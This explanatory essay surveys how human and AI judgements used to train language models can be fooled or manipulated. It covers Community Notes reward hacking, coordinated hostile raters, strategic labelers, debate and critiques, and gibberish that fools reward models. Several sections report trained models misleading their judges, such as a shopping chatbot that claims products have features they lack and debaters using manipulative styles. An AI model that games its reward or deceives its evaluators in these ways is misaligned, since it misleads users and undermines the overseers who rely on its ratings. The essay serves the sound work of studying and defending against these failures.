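Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which a reward model would learn to predict how different types of contributors would rate a note. The system would combine these predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness score, i_n, and use that estimate as the reward for training the LLM that writes notes. Human contributors would still rate every note and decide which ones appear.

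Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Wen and colleagues studied the same problem with individual judges instead of a crowd. The bridging score should make it harder for a model to earn rewards by flattering one political side, but a false note that convinces both sides would still earn a high reward. Li and colleagues also mention that models might write more notes than people have time to rate, which would leave each note with fewer ratings and make its score easier to manipulate.

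Hostile raters could do lasting damage through such a reward. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of notes correcting each of two parties' posts, and both kinds earn the same score. Coordinated raters then lower the scores of accurate notes about one party by 0.2. Under the standard RLHF objective with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of writing those notes by e^(−2), or about 0.14, so their share falls from 50% to 12%. The attackers would no longer have to vote against each correction, because the model would seldom write one. This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the lower scores accurately, and nobody has tested the effect on a trained note writer.

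X adopted part of the proposal in 2025, when it began letting outside developers' AI systems submit notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the interface they use and an AI writer built for it, and stresses that human contributors still control which notes appear. It also cites an Indicator report that eight AI bots were writing half of all notes on X. Early results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) suggest that AI writers can outperform the average human writer.

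In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. Its language model, Grok, drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written in the first three months. Grok uses the feedback to revise each note but isn't retrained on it, unlike the model in Li and colleagues' proposal.

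The people giving feedback had rated 936 notes on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their political leanings were more polarised. Their feedback improved the drafts' Community Notes scores, but suggestions from people with extreme leanings were associated with smaller improvements. Few of the notes received enough ratings to appear.

| Type of note | Share rated helpful | Median number of raters |
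|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 9.0% | 23 |
| Written by AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

The low share for collaborative notes may partly reflect harder posts, since about three quarters of the posts had no other notes. But with a median of five raters, a small, committed group could have a lot of influence. De and colleagues did not look for coordinated manipulation, and they measured improvement with the same kind of ratings that such a group would try to influence.

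Grok adopted about 38% of suggestions that criticized a note's sources but about 1% of those that only expressed a value judgement. This may offer some protection, because a hostile contributor who has to supply a checkable reason probably has less influence than one who only has to vote. But a model that reads suggestions may also adopt a convincing false one.

### When judges exaggerate to get their way

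The judges in the attacks above wanted to spoil the result. Labelers may also misreport their preferences because they want the finished model to share their own tastes, which is a more ordinary motive. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a training method can remove the incentive to misreport. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

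Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. The system adds up the labelers' preferences, so if both are honest, it picks A, which has a total value of 1 against 0.75 for B. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, the two labelers' preferences on detail cancel out, only brevity counts, and the system picks B. The first labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

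Exaggeration can do much more damage than this. For one of the two methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single strategic labeler makes the trained policy almost worthless to the group, however many honest labelers there are. The labeler does this by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

Removing the incentive completely can leave the group much worse off. With k labelers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, give the group only 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best policy would, or about 1.4% for the 70 annotators in the dataset that Wu and colleagues discuss. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeler is terrible when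 everyone else disagrees with that labeler, and so is choosing between two fixed options when nobody likes either.

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, and a typical project may do much better. It assumes that each labeler's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the goal is to maximize the labelers' average satisfaction. It also rules out payments, so it doesn't cover a developer who pays labelers for accuracy. It concerns people who know what they want and misreport it. A strategyproof method doesn't help honest judges who have been fooled by a deceptive answer, because they are already reporting what they believe.

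Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to lie. They estimate each labeler's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If four labelers give a brand name a weight of 0 and a fifth gives it 50, the average is 10 but the median is 0. The method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Labelers can gain less by lying as each person labels more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of labelers also grows.

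The added assumption is that the policy can adjust every feature independently of the others, which it could not do in the example with only two answers. The results are theoretical and don't cover reward models built from neural networks. The median also protects only against a minority of labelers. If three of the five have sincerely come to prefer answers with the brand name, the median will favour the brand too.

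### Several reward models trained on the same labels

Developers can also combine reward models, for example by training several on the same labels from different random starting points, which deals with a different kind of error. Suppose three reward models each give an honest answer a score of 1, but give a piece of gibberish scores of 4, −1 and −2 because their training data contained nothing like it. The first model's score alone would favour the gibberish, but the average of the three (0.33) and the lowest score (−2) both favour the honest answer.

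Now suppose that the judges preferred a certain kind of deceptive answer 60% of the time. All three models learn this from the labels and score such an answer at 1.4. The average and the lowest score are both 1.4, and the models don't disagree, so a developer who treats disagreement as a warning sign would see nothing wrong. This is probably why averaging reward models did not remove the bias that Hahm and colleagues planted, and Adv-RM has the same limitation.

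By the first section's test, combining judges can correct errors in the labels. Combining reward models corrects only errors in how they copy the judges, because more models add no new information about whether the judges were right.

Training several reward models on labels from different people can help against infiltrators. If a developer divides 70 labelers into ten groups and trains one reward model on each group's labels, four corrupt labelers can affect at most four of the ten models. The median score for any answer will then lie within the range of the six honest models' scores. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the labels, so it would copy its judges less accurately. And if the same deceptive answers fool honest people in every group, all ten models will learn to reward them.

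## Giving judges more time, information and help

When the same deceptive answers fool most honest judges, a developer has to improve the judgements themselves. The developer can give judges more time, show them more of the evidence, or have them wait until they know how the advice turned out. Another AI model can help them look for mistakes. For some tasks, a program or an AI judge can replace the human judges.

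### Time and evidence

Extra time helps judges only if they have evidence to check. The task-specific reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment learned from people who had no time limit, yet the policy trained on it still fooled new judges far more often. Those untimed verdicts came from an earlier debate experiment, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes as hiding the passage from judges. They could reread only the arguments about it. The reward model didn't see the passage either. Only the people who set the correct answers had both the passage and unlimited time, so the reading experiment did not test how well a reward model works when its judges have both.

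The evidence judges lack is often what an adversary wants to hide from them, such as the page a cloaked advertisement shows ordinary users. In Lang and colleagues' example of the failed software installation, a judge who could also see the suppressed errors would no longer overvalue hiding them, so training would favour honest logging.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to sources helps people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Some people worked alone, while others saw parts of the output of an AI assistant that searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. The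 quotations raised accuracy on sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and didn't measurably lower it on the others.

Practice may matter more. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. But nobody had optimized these sentences to fool raters, so the study can't show how much practice protects against answers that training has made convincing.

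### Waiting for the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as a conversation ends has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating later. In the paper's main setting, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and buys one or none. Another language model then simulates the outcome, for example that the television doesn't have the 8K resolution the customer needed. The customer rates the chatbot after learning the outcome, and developers train the chatbot on that rating. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't make a bad product turn out well by exaggerating, even when the simulator is inaccurate.

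Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on delayed ones, then tested them with 200 people. The researchers scored each decision −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
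| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings at the end of the conversation did not distinguish the two chatbots. This is useful evidence because it involves real people and a model that training on immediate ratings had pushed toward misleading them, by claiming that products had features they lacked. But the ratings used in training came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how well people's delayed ratings would work as labels.

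People who bought nothing learned nothing new about the products, so a chatbot might escape correction if it talked customers out of good purchases, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips. Some bad advice also has no visible consequence. For example, a reader who accepts a false claim about history may never find out that it was false.

### Critiques from another model

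After one model answers a question, another can write a critique listing any faults it finds in the answer. The judge reads both the answer and the critique before deciding. With the critique, the judge has to check whether an alleged fault is real, which is often easier than finding it.

In two early experiments, critiques written by models helped people find more errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes one in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another, from 2024, in which they caught more bugs in code. Jain and colleagues note that the critic in the 2024 experiment beat individual people, but that people using it did not beat the critic alone.

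Elasky and colleagues investigated when critiques help by pairing stronger AI models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer argued for it unopposed. In three of five pairings, adding a critic that was free to agree or disagree reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before, so J in Rad and colleagues' equation rose by roughly the same amount. That increase would make a J of −0.05 positive, but not a J of −0.2.

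In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and critiques had no effect. The judges also checked less for themselves after reading a critique, and tended to summarize its objections without testing them. In all five pairings, further rounds of argument added almost nothing beyond a single critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that developers should first check whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic writes.

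### Debate between models

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers to the same question. In a typical version, both write an opening argument, read each other's, and reply over a fixed number of rounds. The judge then picks a winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

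Experiments up to 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or inconsistent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false belief about their topic. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

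The two groups started from different levels, which makes debate look somewhat better than it was. If the debate had confused people into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is still a weak training signal, equivalent to a J of about 0.15 if judges are equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

Confident judges were more reliable. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 27.6% of the sample. A developer could keep only their labels, but this might fail against a policy trained to win approval. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges were fully confident in more wrong answers after the model was trained.

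Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges can still be more accurate than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

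### When the helper misleads

A model that helps judges can also mislead them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, they instructed one side to use a manipulative style, such as needless length, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy reliance on information introduced early. This moved the verdicts of 369 people toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

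If such verdicts became training labels, a manipulative side in an otherwise even debate would win 58.6% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, close to the 0.405 in the earlier worked example. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.35 would multiply the odds of the manipulative style by about 32. The advantage might shrink once both sides had learned the style. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point result shows that people are susceptible, but it doesn't measure how often training would produce such arguments.

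Speaking order mattered more, as people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can balance this effect by showing each debate in both orders to different judges. It is harder to protect judges from manipulation they don't notice. Only 30% of people identified the manipulative side, and those who did sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

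Judges may also trust a helper too much. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw the assistant's verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unassisted people on sentences the assistant got wrong. The more practised raters were less accurate overall when they saw the full output with its verdict and confidence.

Training the critic can make this worse. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. The policy's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between its peak without a critic and its peak when a program checked the answers. But a tight limit can stop a critic from explaining a real mistake clearly.

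Defenders of assistance can reply that a helper only has to prevent more mistakes than it causes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking legal requirements, found that reviewers followed some of the assistant's bad recommendations but caught most of them, and that the good recommendations helped more than the bad ones hurt. Developers can also choose what judges see. Jain and colleagues' quotations avoided the harm that verdicts caused, and so did showing two opposing AI analyses, but neither improved accuracy. The reply is strongest for helpers not trained against their judges. None of these human studies trained a helper to win people's approval, and a helper rewarded for winning it would have the same incentive to mislead as the policy it criticizes.

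### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known one, runs tests on code, or checks each step of a formal proof. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. They note an exception for decentralized training, where untrusted computers produce some of the answers the policy learns from.

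Attackers could still alter the example answers that a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins, or corrupt whoever writes the tests. Sanderson and colleagues found that later training on clean preferences suppressed a trigger planted in the example answers, but they did not test whether training with rule-checked rewards would do the same.

A checking program can also check only what somebody has specified. A wrong program that passes every test earns the same reward as a right one, so training doesn't favor the right one. That is how Wen and colleagues' two-test reward produced wrong programs that later passed the judges' own tests. Formal proofs leave much less room for such errors, but a person still has to decide whether the statement proved is the one that matters.

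Many tasks have no such check. Kenton and colleagues' examples include summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as a sign of recent progress in mathematics. They add that evaluating scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer.

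### Replacing people with AI judges

Developers already use AI judges for some of this work. Elasky and colleagues write that training on tasks that are hard to check by program relies substantially on human experts, language models, or both. Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, write that people still help train AI raters and evaluate models. Kenton and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, write that AI feedback could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers, and that it would be natural to use each generation of models to judge the next. None of the three groups says what share of training labels now comes from AI.

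An adversary who can obtain an AI judge's scores can practise fooling it without limit. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this. Language models write by choosing tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. Zhang and colleagues changed which piece of text each number stood for, so the attacking model's sentences reached the reward model as gibberish. They then trained the attacking model on the resulting scores, without access to the reward model's internal workings.

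The attack's main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. Gibberish from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never did, so the model could recognize ordinary nonsense. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the second version's 26-point lead means people would almost certainly prefer its gibberish to GPT-5's answers.

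The attack had no KL penalty and was designed to move away from ordinary language, so a chatbot in normal training would be unlikely to find these strings. People would also reject them at once. By the first section's test, the fault is in the reward model, not in human judgement. But it shows what a developer loses by removing people from the process, because the model ranked high on a benchmark and still failed to recognize nonsense. Readable tricks work too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, could make AI judges give high scores whatever the answer.

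### What better judgements cost

Published payments for human judgements range from about a dollar to nine dollars.

| Judgement | Time allowed or expected | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | $1.50–$3 |
| Program (Wen and colleagues) | 10 minutes | $1–$9 |
| Debate about a detective story (Liu and colleagues) | 15 minutes | $4.50–$5 |

Jain and colleagues don't report pay, but their raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour on the full set of sentences and 14.8 on the harder ones with quotations to read. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, a rating would cost about $0.71 on the full set and $1.22 on the harder sentences. None of these studies gives the price of an AI judgement, which depends partly on how many times the model runs. Jain and colleagues ran theirs 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict.

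Dividing the work between an AI rater and people can cost less than having people do all of it. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other 280 sentences to people, who were also given quotations. When the majority verdict of several people decided those sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone and 80.6% for majorities of unassisted people. At $18 an hour and 5.5 ratings per sentence, having people rate every sentence would cost about $7,500, while having them rate only the 280 would cost about $1,900, plus the cost of running the AI.

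This division relies on the AI rater being unsure when it is wrong. Going by Jain and colleagues' figures, about three quarters of the remaining mistakes were on sentences that people never saw because the AI had been confident about them. A policy trained against the AI rater would learn to produce more sentences that the rater confidently misjudges. Developers would also need to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.
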